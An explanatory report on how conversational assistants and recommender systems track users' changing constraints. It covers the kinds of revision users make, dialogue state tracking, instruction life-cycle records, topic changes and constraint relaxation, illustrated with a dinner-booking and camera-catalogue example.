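# How conversational assistants track and infer a user's changing constraints

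## What changes when a user refines a request

When people use a conversational assistant to choose a restaurant, plan a trip, research a question or change a piece of software, they seldom put everything they want into the first message. They add details later, and some of their earlier requirements stop applying. Most assistants now run on large language models, which produce each reply from the text of the conversation so far. After a few turns, that text contains both current and outdated requirements, often with only a later remark like "actually, make it Saturday" to distinguish them. The assistant has to work out which requirements still apply and what to do about everything the user left out.

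### Constraints, preferences and what nobody said

A *constraint* is a requirement that an answer must satisfy however good it is otherwise, such as a date, a word limit or a price cap. A *preference* is something the user wants more or less of but would trade against other things. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this distinction in *Is That Clear?*. Each of their six everyday scenarios contained three smaller decisions, and each decision paired a hard constraint with a preference that the scenario left open. In the smart-lock scenario, the lock had to be installed within a week, and participants could choose to fit it themselves or have someone come. Either choice could meet the deadline. In a group-dinner scenario, the constraints were separate payments, seats together at one table, and a budget per person that covered booking fees.

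A user's wording does not always show whether something is a constraint or a preference. "Under $40" is a constraint and "somewhere cheap" is a preference, but "around $40" could be either. If the assistant treats every preference as a constraint, soon no restaurant will qualify. If it mistakes a firm budget for a preference, it may suggest a restaurant the user can't afford because the view is nicer.

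The basis for the assistant's belief about what the user wants also matters. The user may have stated it, or it may be implied, as "one guest is vegetarian" implies that the kitchen must offer a vegetarian meal. The assistant may be guessing, for instance that a party with a vegetarian in it would like a health-food restaurant. The question may also be open, such as which cuisine the user wants when nobody has mentioned one. An *unstated preference* is a wish that the user has, or may have, but hasn't expressed.

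Users often have reasons and reactions that they leave out of their messages. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with language models about their own tasks and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip. The participant's notes describe an anxious, inexperienced international traveller who found the assistant's checklist generic and thought it overlooked the conference that the trip was for. The participant's next message asked for a structured breakdown without complaining about the checklist.

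An *underspecified request* leaves open several answers that the user would not value equally. The unequal value matters because nearly every request leaves something open, and most of these gaps are harmless. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) sorted what researchers omit from their queries into scope (a period, place or population), precise terminology, and preferences about the answer, such as which criteria a comparison should use. People omit these details partly out of laziness, but someone new to a field may also not know the technical term, or may not yet know what they are looking for.

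### How a request moves

The nine kinds of change below draw on several recent taxonomies. Real messages often combine two or three of them.

| Kind of change | Example | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detail revealed late | "I should have said, I'm vegan." | The same wish, now better known |
| Addition | "It also needs parking." | Everything so far, plus parking |
| Amendment | "How about Brooklyn instead?" | Brooklyn replaces the earlier place |
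| Withdrawal | "Forget the parking." | Everything except parking |
| One-time exception | "Skip the photos for this list." | Photos return with the next list |
| Condition | "If it's over a mile away, add the taxi fare." | The rule applies only to distant places |
| Expiry | "Until Sunday, stay near the hotel." | The rule lapses on Monday, with no further message |
| Change proposed, then rejected | "Should we do lunch? No, keep dinner." | Nothing has changed |
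| Switch to a related task | "Good, now book the second one." | A new task that keeps the date and party size |

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) formalize three of these in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They describe a user's intent as a task *f*, a set *C* of details it needs, and the part of *C* that the user has revealed so far. A late detail adds to the revealed part without changing *f* or *C*. An amendment changes a value in *C* but not the number of revealed details. A switch replaces *f*, and any details the two tasks share carry over. The scheme cannot represent withdrawal, because within one task a detail can be revealed or changed but not removed.

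*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) treats each instruction as having a start and possibly an end. An *active constraint* is in force at the current turn, a *withdrawn constraint* has been cancelled by the user, and a *superseded constraint* has been replaced by a newer version. Users often supersede a constraint without mentioning the old value, so the assistant has to infer that the new one replaces it. Yang also distinguishes a withdrawal, which is permanent, from a similar-looking request such as "just this once", which suspends a constraint temporarily. If the assistant treats this exception as a withdrawal, its current reply will be correct, but it will fail to apply the constraint again once the exception ends.

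Requests are also difficult to track when a user suggests a change and then rejects it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is buying four bags for $300 and wonders about buying two for $150. The conversation up to that point is the same whether the user then accepts the idea or drops it, so the right answer depends entirely on that later decision. The paper uses "active intent" for the requirements that remain in effect, as opposed to everything mentioned in the conversation.

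Constraints can also come from the assistant. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, describe a developer working with a coding agent, an assistant that edits files and runs commands itself. The developer opens with a broad aim, accepts the agent's plan in turn 3, adds edge cases in turn 8 and cancels an earlier requirement in a second session. When the researchers reconstruct what such a developer wanted, they count a proposal from the agent as a requirement only if the developer explicitly approved it.

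### A dinner for six

Suppose a user is arranging a dinner and sends six messages, with a reply after each.

| Turn | What the user asks for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three restaurants for Friday, six people, up to $40 each, sorted by price, with map links | Starts the list of constraints |
| 2 | One guest is vegetarian | Adds a constraint by implication |
| 3 | Make it Saturday | Saturday supersedes Friday |
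| 4 | Drop the map links and forget the budget | Withdraws two constraints |
| 5 | "Would outdoor seating be better? No, it may rain, leave it." | Proposes a change and rejects it |
| 6 | "Just this once, sort by distance." | Suspends the price order for one reply |

The *constraint state* is the full record, at one turn, of which constraints are active and which have ended. At turn 6, a correct reply names three restaurants, at any price, that can seat six on Saturday and feed a vegetarian. It lists the nearest first and leaves out map links. If the user then asks for three more, the new list should be sorted by price again. Turn 4 removed the $40 ceiling but not the sort order, since a person can stop caring about the ceiling and still want cheaper places listed first. The words "just this once" in turn 6 confirm that the user still expects the usual order.

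The user still hasn't said where the distance is measured from, and it is unclear whether the vegetarian needs one decent main course or a real choice. The remark about rain explains why the user dropped the idea of sitting outside. It might also mean the user wants somewhere sheltered, but by saying "leave it" the user asked for no change.

The assistant can make four errors in this conversation. It can drop an active constraint, for example by suggesting a steakhouse with nothing for the vegetarian. It can *relapse*, or act on a constraint that has ended, by looking for tables on Friday or continuing to add map links. It can treat the rejected idea as accepted and return three terraces, which is not a relapse because outdoor seating was never a constraint. It can also invent a preference, for example by reading "forget the budget" as a wish for expensive restaurants.

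*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns in logs of 20,574 real coding sessions. In 38.33% of the breakdowns, the agent violated a constraint that the developer had stated. In 26.95%, it misread what the developer intended, and 44.10% of those misreadings stemmed from a consequential gap in the request. One developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages to click through but got a page that scrolls endlessly. The study counts only breakdowns that the developer objected to in the chat, so it misses errors that nobody noticed.

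Users probably miss many errors. Stray map links are easy to see, but a reply at turn 6 that still applied the $40 cap would look fine, because it would list three plausible restaurants without mentioning the more expensive ones it had left out. To catch a dropped constraint, the user would have to remember requirements from six messages and check each restaurant against them, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

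In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 21 participants each judged one correct answer, one with a factual error and one that broke a stated requirement. Only six spotted the broken requirement, and one spotted the factual error. In the main experiment, 143 of 180 people said they always or often compare options and check details when working with AI. Yet participants who had first answered the assistant's questions about their preferences spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a constraint.

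A polished response may make users less likely to point out what the assistant is missing. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users gave more direction at the outset but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context. Some may have tested the result outside the chat, which would not appear in the data.

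### How often people refine

Refinement is common in conversations that go beyond one exchange, but the figures depend heavily on which conversations a study includes. Wen and colleagues followed three junior researchers for two weeks as they used a deep research agent, a program that searches in many steps and writes a long report with citations. In conversations where a researcher had reformulated the query, they compared the first version with the last. In 176 of the 203 pairs, the final query contained information that the first lacked. Among those 176, the first query left out scope in 45% of cases, terminology in 37% and preferences in 33%, with some overlap. These counts are good evidence of what people add when they rewrite a query, but not of how often they rewrite one, because every conversation in the sample contained a rewrite.

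In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified 74,998 messages that developers sent to assistants inside their code editors. Requests to modify existing or half-finished code made up 24.84% of the messages, corrections of an assistant that had misunderstood the request made up 7.21%, and requests to build something new made up 5.86%. The researchers call this progressive specification, where developers look at a partial result and then say what should be different. Developers do this partly because they change their minds and partly to correct the assistant's mistakes.

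*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back after about 46% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Pushback includes reports that something failed, so the 46% doesn't measure how often users changed their constraints.

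Lu and colleagues traced each requirement of a finished coding task to the messages behind it, and found that 87.6% of tasks relied on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised after the opening message. For tasks confined to one session, a description written from the first message alone covered 49% of the requirements on a reference list, compared with 78% for one written from the whole conversation. Most of these tasks come from SWE-chat, however, so the two studies are not independent. Lu and colleagues also kept only work that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, which leaves out the small jobs that a single message can settle.

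Many conversations end after one user message. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions from professional software engineers and found that 50.9% contained a single user message and only 33% had three or more. Jin and colleagues report a similar pattern in general chat, where single exchanges account for over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, two big public collections of chatbot conversations. The *MonitrLLM* (2026) pilot found follow-ups more often, in 61.5% of conversations. Its participants reported a failure in 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up and in 12.0% of those without, which again suggests that users often refine a request to repair a failure.

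The share of follow-up messages counted as revisions varies with how a study labels them. Of the WildChat messages analysed in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), 26.51% were renewed attempts at an earlier request with feedback on what to change. Jin and colleagues classed only 2.9% of the messages in their own data as re-attempts or revisions, but 57.0% as extending or building on the earlier task, a category broad enough to include many added constraints.

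Withdrawals, one-time exceptions and rejected ideas are harder to find in these counts because most of the schemes group them into broader classes such as modification or feedback. Lu and colleagues provide partial evidence by labelling what later sessions contributed to tasks that ran over several sessions. Of those labels, 36.8% were for new behaviour and 27.6% for changing or replacing an earlier requirement. Outright changes of goal seem rarer. Baumann and colleagues classed users as "mind changers" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code and in 8.0% of other sessions. "Expert nitpickers", who kept the same goal throughout and corrected the details, were much more common.

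## Recording which constraints are in force

An assistant can reread the whole conversation before each reply to work out which requirements still apply, or it can keep a separate record of them and update it after every message. Engineers who built telephone booking systems took the second approach years before today's chatbots and called the task *dialogue state tracking*.

### Slots, values and joint goal accuracy

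*The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) compared 31 programs that tracked what callers wanted from a restaurant-finding service. The organisers listed in advance the *slots* a caller could constrain (area, food, name and price range) and the possible values for each, from three price ranges to 113 restaurant names. At every turn, the record marked each slot with a value, with "Dontcare" if the caller had no preference, or with "None" if the caller had not yet given one.

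In a sample call, someone asks for a cheap place in the north, hears about a café, and then asks for something similar, "maybe in the south". The area changes to south and the price range stays cheap. Under the organisers' standard labelling, each slot holds the value the caller asserted most recently. In about 40% of the calls, the caller changed a constraint in this way, nearly always the one on food.

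The trackers also had to handle bad phone audio, so each one output a *belief state*, a set of probabilities over possible states, instead of a single answer. A simple baseline that kept the value recognized with the most confidence so far got all the caller's constraints right in 61.9% of the scored turns. Another baseline, which included a simple model of changing goals, reached 71.9%. The best entry reached 78.4%, so a large part of the gain over the first baseline came from dropping old values.

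Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, applied the approach to 10,438 written conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and four other domains. Pairs of people played a tourist and a clerk. The clerk typed the tourist's constraints into a web form that searched a database. The form kept its contents from turn to turn, so it also served as a record of the constraints in force.

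The standard measure for such trackers is *joint goal accuracy*. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) defines it as the share of user turns at which every slot and value in the tracker's record exactly matches the correct record. A tracker that got each of five slots right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only about 77% of the time. On the restaurant part of MultiWOZ, Budzianowski and colleagues' tracker scored 89.7% slot by slot and 80.9% jointly. This strict measure suits booking because a table on the wrong day is useless even if the area and party size are right.

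Slot-by-slot accuracy can overstate how well a tracker performs when most slots are empty. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) gives an example with 135 slots in which the tracker correctly leaves 130 empty, fills three correctly and gets two wrong, for a slot accuracy of 0.98. Joint goal accuracy can understate performance. According to *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022), a mistake near the start of a conversation can hold the score at zero until the end, because the wrong value stays in the record. A turn can also fail only because the model filled in a slot at the wrong moment. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) describes two less strict measures, one that ignores slots nobody has mentioned and another that penalizes errors carried over from earlier turns less heavily.

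Exact tracking remains difficult for language models. *GEM* (2026) reports that a system built from specialised components reached 65.19% joint goal accuracy on a later version of MultiWOZ. The best method in its comparison that used a large language model for the whole task scored 38.43%.

### What a fixed list cannot hold

*Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019) describes a tracker that performs one operation on each slot in every update. It keeps the old value, overwrites it, marks the slot as "don't care" or deletes the value. Deletion leaves the slot blank, as it was before the conversation began, so a constraint that the user withdrew looks the same in the record as one the user never mentioned.

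A slot list could hold the day, party size and price cap from the dinner for six. It would have no place for map links or sort order unless the designers had anticipated them. Even with a sort-order slot, it couldn't record that results are usually sorted by price and that sorting by distance applies to one reply only. It also couldn't record conditions or expiry dates.

Constraints are also difficult to track because people pursue several goals at once. A traveller may want to compare a week in one city with a long weekend in another, and each plan has its own dates and budget. *Frames* (2017) introduced the task of tracking several sets of slots side by side. In Schulz, Zumer and colleagues' *A Frame Tracking Model for Memory-Enhanced Dialogue Systems* (2017), each goal gets its own set, and the model predicts which one the user is referring to. This allows users to compare plans, but somebody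 still has to choose the slots in advance.

### An instruction with a life cycle

StateIF, the system that Yang presents in *When Instructions Change*, drops the slots and gives every instruction its own record. The record has eight fields:

- an identifier
- the content, in words
- the source, which is the system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant), the user or the assistant
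- the turn at which the instruction first appeared
- the scope, which is the whole session, the current turn, the next *k* turns, or as long as some condition holds
- the status
- the instruction that caused the latest change of status
- the condition, if there is one

An instruction can be active, superseded, revoked ("withdrawn" in this report), expired, dormant (its condition is false) or in conflict (it has lost to an instruction from a higher-ranking source). Seven actions move instructions between these six statuses, but Yang settles conflicts between sources by rank instead.

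| Action | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "It also needs parking." | Parking becomes active |
| Override | "Make it Saturday." | Friday becomes superseded and Saturday active |
| Revoke | "Drop the map links." | Map links become revoked |
| Except | "Just this once, sort by distance." | Price order becomes superseded for one turn, then active again; the exception expires |
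| Conditional | "If it's over a mile away, add the taxi fare." | The rule is dormant, and active whenever the condition holds |
| Reaffirm | "Saturday, as I said." | No change |
| Expire | Sunday passes after "until Sunday, stay near the hotel" | The rule becomes expired |

The record has to show that an exception, unlike a withdrawal, will end. When the user says "just this once", StateIF creates a new instruction, "sort by distance", with a scope of one turn. It marks the instruction to sort by price as superseded and records which instruction replaced it. After that turn, the new instruction expires and the price order becomes active again. Friday is also marked "superseded", even though it was replaced permanently, so to distinguish the two cases a program has to look up what replaced each instruction and whether the replacement has a time limit.

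Yang argues against using a low priority score to mark an instruction as withdrawn, because a low score matters only when two instructions compete. After turn 4 of the dinner conversation, nothing competes with the map links, so an assistant that ranked them last could still include them without breaking another rule. One could reserve a score of zero for "off", but that score would then be serving as a status, and it wouldn't record whether or when the instruction should return.

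### Active constraints and tombstones

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) describes a simpler record with two lists. The state after turn *t* is a pair (*A*, *R*), where *A* contains the active constraints and *R* contains the *tombstones*, the entries for constraints that the user has withdrawn or replaced. A new constraint goes into *A*. When the user amends a constraint, the new version goes into *A* and the old version moves to *R*. When the user withdraws a constraint, it moves to *R*. If the user asks again for something with a tombstone, the constraint goes back to *A*.

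In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Varshney and Yadav apply tombstones, an idea from Zhu (2026), to conversations about code. Zhu compares the record to a medical chart, where a prescription stays on file after the doctor has stopped it. Each entry contains the constraint's wording, the checker that tests for it and its history. The entry stays in the record after the user withdraws the constraint, but the assistant no longer has to follow it.

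Keeping the entry for map links as a tombstone lets a checker test whether later replies still contain the links, which is how Zhu detects relapse. The assistant can also restore the entry if the user says "actually, put the links back".

*Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) recommends erasing outdated information. Its memory system compares each stored fact about the user with each new one and keeps the stored fact, the new one, both or neither. For instance, it deletes both a stored "has a cold" and a new "is over the cold". The paper argues that a leftover mention can prompt what the model should forget, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. In support of this, Varshney and Yadav found that relapse increased when they listed the withdrawn rules in the prompt under a "do not follow" heading. But their result concerns what the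 model reads when it writes a reply, and the stored record can contain more than that. Zhu's system keeps the tombstones on file and builds its specification for the model from the active constraints.

The two-list state doesn't record scopes, conditions or sources. At turn 6 of the dinner conversation, it would have to record "sort by distance" as an amendment and the price order as a tombstone. The user doesn't mention sorting at turn 7, so the price order would not be restored. The two lists are enough for a conversation with only additions, amendments and withdrawals, and they have fewer fields to get wrong.

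### The dinner, turn by turn

The table below applies the fuller record to the six messages about dinner and a seventh, in which the user asks for three more restaurants. "Suspended" marks a constraint that an exception temporarily overrides. A dash means the constraint is not in the record.

| Constraint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three restaurants | active | active | active | active | active | active | active |
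| Table for six | active | active | active | active | active | active | active |
| Friday | active | active | superseded | superseded | superseded | superseded | superseded |
| Saturday | – | – | active | active | active | active | active |
| Up to $40 each | active | active | active | withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Map links | active | active | active | withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn |
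| Vegetarian meal | – | active | active | active | active | active | active |
| Sorted by price | active | active | active | active | active | suspended | active |
| Sorted by distance | – | – | – | – | – | active | expired |
| Outdoor seating | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The assistant writes each reply by reading down that turn's column and applying the active entries. The price order becomes active again at turn 7, although the user hasn't mentioned it since turn 1. This requires the program to deactivate expired entries before it reads the new message, because users rarely say that an exception is over.

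Outdoor seating never enters the record, since the user raised and rejected it in a single message. It shouldn't get a tombstone either, because that would imply the user had once required it. A checker might then report that the assistant had gone back to a dropped requirement when a good restaurant just happened to have outdoor seating.

A user may also propose a change in one message and accept or reject it in the next, after the assistant replies, as in the test conversations that Chen and colleagues built. None of StateIF's six statuses means "proposed". The closest is "dormant", with the user's acceptance as the condition.

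The vegetarian row shows another gap, because the user only implied that constraint. StateIF records who gave an instruction but has no field for whether that person stated it or the assistant inferred it. A designer who wants the assistant to drop its own inferences more readily than the user's stated constraints would have to add that field.

### What the designer has to decide

With a fixed vocabulary, a new value automatically replaces the old one. A day slot holds one day, so writing Saturday erases Friday. With free text, the program must first recognise that "make it Saturday" and "dinner on Friday" concern the same thing. A compromise is to sort constraints into families and allow one active member of each. Varshney and Yadav do this. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does too, dividing constraints into 12 groups whose members exclude one another. The rule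 works for word limits and sort orders. It would fail for diets, because a second guest's nut allergy doesn't replace the first guest's vegetarianism. Yang therefore separates instructions of the same type that can both hold from those that can't.

A constraint's scope is easy to record when the user states it, as in "just this once", and harder when the user doesn't. "Sort by price" probably lasts for the whole search, while "three restaurants" may describe only the first list. StateIF measures scope in turns or by a condition, so "until Sunday" has to become a condition on the date.

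When two messages from the same user conflict, the later one normally takes precedence. When the system message and the user conflict, Yang goes by source instead, ranking the system first, then the user, then the assistant. In one of Yang's examples, the system message forbids quoting internal prices and the user later asks for them. Yang keeps the ban active and records the request as in conflict.

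A designer also has to choose when an entry begins. StateIF records an instruction as soon as someone gives it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), which studies people building software with AI, proposes a ledger that records a constraint only when the user confirms that a result satisfies it. Each entry shows the turn when it was established, and the user can retire it. Such a ledger protects things that already work, like an approval dialog that a later edit might remove. It would do little for the vegetarian guest, because the need for a vegetarian meal would not be in the ledger until the user had approved a suitable list.

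### Messages that are hard to read

All these records depend on a person or program turning each message into the right update. "Make it Saturday" is easy to record, but "My sister's train gets in on Saturday at four" might also mean the dinner has to move, even though it doesn't mention Friday or the booking. Yang lists such implicit overrides as a separate type of conflict.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) offers a rule for a similar problem in the stored memories of AI agents. Its program looks for pairs of memories that contradict each other and withholds the demonstrably older one, up to a maximum number of memories. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and notes an unresolved conflict. Applied to a conversation, this rule would correctly replace Friday with Saturday. It would get turn 6 wrong, because "sort by distance" contradicts "sort by price" and is newer,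 yet applies to only one reply. The older rule that a slot holds the latest value would give the same two results. Contradiction and recency are good evidence that the user has amended a constraint, but they don't show how long the new version should last.

"Forget that" is harder still. If the user had said it right after "Make it Saturday", they might have meant that the dinner was back on Friday, that the day was now open, or that the dinner was off. Simply withdrawing Saturday would leave the record with no day. If the record also shows that Saturday replaced Friday, the assistant can undo the change and write "Back to Friday, then", which gives the user a chance to object. Chen and colleagues kept such cases out of their tests by requiring every change to specify exactly what it replaces and with what. Their scores therefore reflect how models handle clear changes, and messages like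 "forget that" could well produce more errors. By contrast, Yang's simulated users sometimes refer to instructions from much earlier in the conversation or nest one negation inside another, and a program checks each update for mistakes such as an exception recorded as a withdrawal.

The assistant also has to notice when the user changes topic. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten models, at each user message, whether the user was refining the current topic or changing it, and which earlier turns were still relevant. At a topic change, no earlier turn was relevant. The *over-carry rate* is the share of topic changes at which a model listed at least one earlier turn.

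On question-and-answer conversations, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 0.973 out of 1 for detecting topic changes (an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms). Its over-carry rate, the share of topic changes at which it still listed earlier turns as relevant, was 0.3%. On casual chat, its detection score fell to 0.763 and over-carry rose to 31%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini detected changes in casual chat slightly better, at 0.812, but listed earlier turns as relevant at every change. Recognising a new topic and setting aside the old material are evidently separate skills. Most models missed more topic changes when these came later in the conversation. A cue phrase at the switch helped, and cut o3's over-carry on casual chat to 18%. Newer models may well do better, but the test joined separate conversations together, and real topic changes are less abrupt.

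Deciding which constraints still apply takes more than a yes-or-no answer about the topic. Tack and colleagues carry over the details that two tasks share, and some older slot trackers did something similar. The tracker in *A Fast and Robust BERT-based Dialogue State Tracker for Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset* (2020) searches earlier turns for values to reuse when the user switches to another service, and takes the most recent if it finds several. If the dinner organiser next asks for a taxi, Saturday and the party of six should carry over, but the vegetarian meal shouldn't. A request to answer in Spanish would apply to both tasks.

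The user may also return to an earlier topic. Jia and colleagues keep a history of topics, each with its own set of constraints, and at every turn the simulated user continues the current topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one. Varshney and Yadav likewise have users digress and then resume the task with its constraints intact. When someone planning a dinner asks about a film, the question doesn't show whether they have finished planning the dinner. Marking the dinner's constraints as dormant is safer than deleting them, because the user can then say "OK, back to Saturday" without having to restate them.

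## How recommender systems handle revised preferences

An assistant may have an up-to-date record of a user's constraints but find no item that satisfies them. Users also often revise a request because of what the assistant has just shown them. Researchers worked on both problems long before language models, in *conversational recommender systems*, programs that help someone choose an item over several turns. Most of these programs searched a catalogue that listed the same features for every item, and many took their input from buttons and forms. They are now outdated, but the same problems arise in free text and are easier to see in a small catalogue.

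| Camera | Price | Weight | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $480 | 520 g | 12x |
| B | $620 | 380 g | 12x |
| C | $450 | 350 g | 5x |
| D | $390 | 560 g | 15x |

### Feedback as a constraint

A *critique* is feedback, such as "cheaper", that asks for a change in one or more features of a shown item. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1982 proposal for reformulating database queries. The first recommender to use critiques was FindMe, a browsing and shopping system from the 1990s, according to *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (Medlar, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

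In a critiquing system, a user viewing an item can press "cheaper". The program then discards every item that costs as much or more and shows the remaining one most similar to the item on screen. Medlar and colleagues explain that designers usually treat a critique as a constraint on all items, because someone who finds a plane ticket too expensive won't want to see a more expensive one. Critiquing also suits people who are still working out what they want, since a shopper who doesn't know how much a camera should weigh can still tell that 560 g is too heavy.

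Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Dynamic Critiquing*, objected that a critique of a single feature eliminates too few unsuitable items. Starting from camera A, "cheaper" leaves both C and D, and doesn't show that C has less than half the zoom or that D is heavier. A *compound critique* changes several features at once. From A, the program could offer "cheaper and lighter, but less zoom", which leads to C, or "cheaper with more zoom, but heavier", which leads to D. Each button shows what the user would give up for the lower price.

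### Prompting the user to say more

People tend to critique the features that vary among the items they can see. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) describes a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all weigh about 3 kg, so the shopper may never think to ask for a lighter one. The paper's system shows the best matches alongside a few *suggestions*, which are items that could become the best matches if the user added one more preference.

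To find good suggestions, the program looks for items that would become *Pareto-optimal* if the user added a preference. An item is Pareto-optimal when no other item is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. Suppose the camera buyer has asked only for a low price. D is the best match, and C is a good suggestion because it would become Pareto-optimal if the buyer also wanted a light camera. A and B are poor suggestions. Neither would become Pareto-optimal if the buyer also wanted less weight, because C is cheaper and lighter than both, or more zoom, because D is cheaper and has a longer zoom.

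Viappiani and colleagues score each possible suggestion by the probability that a further preference would make it Pareto-optimal:

*F* = 1 − ∏(1 − *P*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ)

The product runs over the features that the user hasn't mentioned. *P*ᵢ is the probability that the user has a preference about feature *i*, and *δ*ᵢ is the probability that such a preference would put this item ahead of everything that currently beats it. In the housing example, a student has asked only for low rent, and the program assigns a 0.5 chance of a hidden preference to each other feature. One unfurnished studio has *δ* values of 0.5 for housing type, 0.2 for distance to the university and 0.5 for furnishing. Its score is 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.494, the highest on the list.

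In a study with 40 people, these suggestions increased decision accuracy by up to 78% with about the same effort. A choice counted as accurate if the person still preferred it after looking through all the options. This test is stricter than asking whether people were satisfied, since a shopper who never saw a light laptop may be happy with a heavy one.

### When nothing matches

Now suppose the buyer wants a camera that costs up to $500, weighs up to 400 g and has at least a 10x zoom. No camera meets all three constraints, although each meets at least one. *Constraint relaxation* means loosening or dropping a constraint so that at least one item qualifies. Dropping the price cap makes B a match, dropping the weight limit makes A and D matches, and dropping the zoom requirement makes C a match.

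A *minimal conflict* is a set of constraints that no item satisfies in full, although dropping any one of them would leave a set that some item satisfies. Here the only minimal conflict contains all three constraints, so the user can drop any one of them to get a match. If B sold out, weight and zoom would conflict on their own. An assistant that then offered to lift the price cap would waste the user's time, because still no item would match. If there are several minimal conflicts, the user has to relax at least one constraint in each.

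The Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken restaurant guide, let the user decide which constraint to give up. In a sample conversation from *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2004), a user asks for a cheap Indian restaurant in Palo Alto. The advisor finds none and offers to search "for any price", but the user declines and asks for Chinese food instead. A program can work out which constraints conflict, but it often can't tell which of them the user would rather give up. For the cameras, it would help to present the options together: A if 520 g is acceptable, B if the user can spend $620, or C if a 5x zoom is enough.

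A recommender can also rank near misses without asking the user. Viappiani and colleagues use *soft constraints*, which penalise an item by how far it falls short. If the user wants a flat of at least 30 square metres, the penalty is 0 at 30 or above and rises steadily to 1 as the size falls to 25. A soft constraint behaves like a preference because a good score on another attribute can make up for a shortfall.

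One could rank the cameras by penalties that reach 1 at $200 over the cap, 200 g over the weight limit or 5x below the required zoom, with the lowest penalty first. A and B would tie at 0.6, followed by D at 0.8 and C at 1. If the price penalty reached 1 at $150 over instead, B's penalty would rise to 0.8 and A alone would come first. The ranking depends on how dollars trade off against grams, which the user never specified. This method could also rank B near the top for someone who doesn't have $620.

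*MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies constraint relaxation to a cinema-booking assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The user picks a film, theatre, date, time and seats in that order. The assistant records each preference as hard ("must", "need") or soft ("ideally"), treats unclear cases as soft, and tracks how many alternatives remain at each step. If there aren't four adjacent seats and the user can only go on one date, for example, it suggests going back to choose another theatre.

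When the user agrees to go back, the assistant records the failed path as a dead end, linked to the preference that caused it. If the user later stops insisting on an IMAX screen, the assistant deletes the dead ends linked to that preference. Otherwise, it would keep avoiding theatres because of a constraint the user had withdrawn, and the user would have no obvious way to notice.

In an experiment with 33 students, bookings made with MAESTRO violated fewer hard preferences than bookings made with an ordinary assistant that had the full chat history (*p* = 0.047). MAESTRO users also made fewer intermediate choices that violated a hard preference (*p* = 0.008). The share of fully correct bookings and the time taken did not differ significantly. MAESTRO also filtered and sorted the options on a redesigned screen, so the improvements can't be attributed to the preference record alone.

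### How long a critique should last

Suppose the camera buyer drops the weight limit. Cameras A and D now qualify, and the assistant shows A because its weight is closer to the old limit. The buyer says "cheaper" and sees D, then says "lighter".

Neither reading of "cheaper" produces a reply that is much help by itself. If it still means less than $480, the assistant has nothing left to recommend, because D is the only camera under that price with enough zoom. If it no longer applies, the assistant returns to A, which the buyer has just passed over.

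Early critiquing systems generally dropped each critique after applying it. Viappiani and colleagues show how this can send a user back and forth between the same options. In their housing example, a student sees a cheap furnished room, asks for something unfurnished, and gets a flat for 600 francs, 14 minutes from the university. The student then asks for a place within 10 minutes and gets one for 800 francs. Asking for something cheaper leads back to the 600-franc flat, and the cycle repeats. The system never shows the studio that would suit the student best, which costs 600 francs and is 5 minutes away. A program that kept the earlier critiques would have reached it in two steps. Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) likewise found that ignoring earlier critiques made recommenders inefficient and confused users, and built a version that uses the critiquing history as well as the latest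 critique.

But the camera example shows that treating every critique as a permanent constraint can leave nothing to recommend. When the buyer said "cheaper", they didn't know that the only cheaper camera with enough zoom weighed 560 g. Now that they know, $480 for A may look more reasonable. Medlar and colleagues treat "too much" at some value as evidence that the best value is at or below it. That inference works well for a single adjustable setting, such as the speed of a game character. In a catalogue, items that differ in one feature usually differ in others too, so the user's first reaction to a price may change once they see the alternatives.

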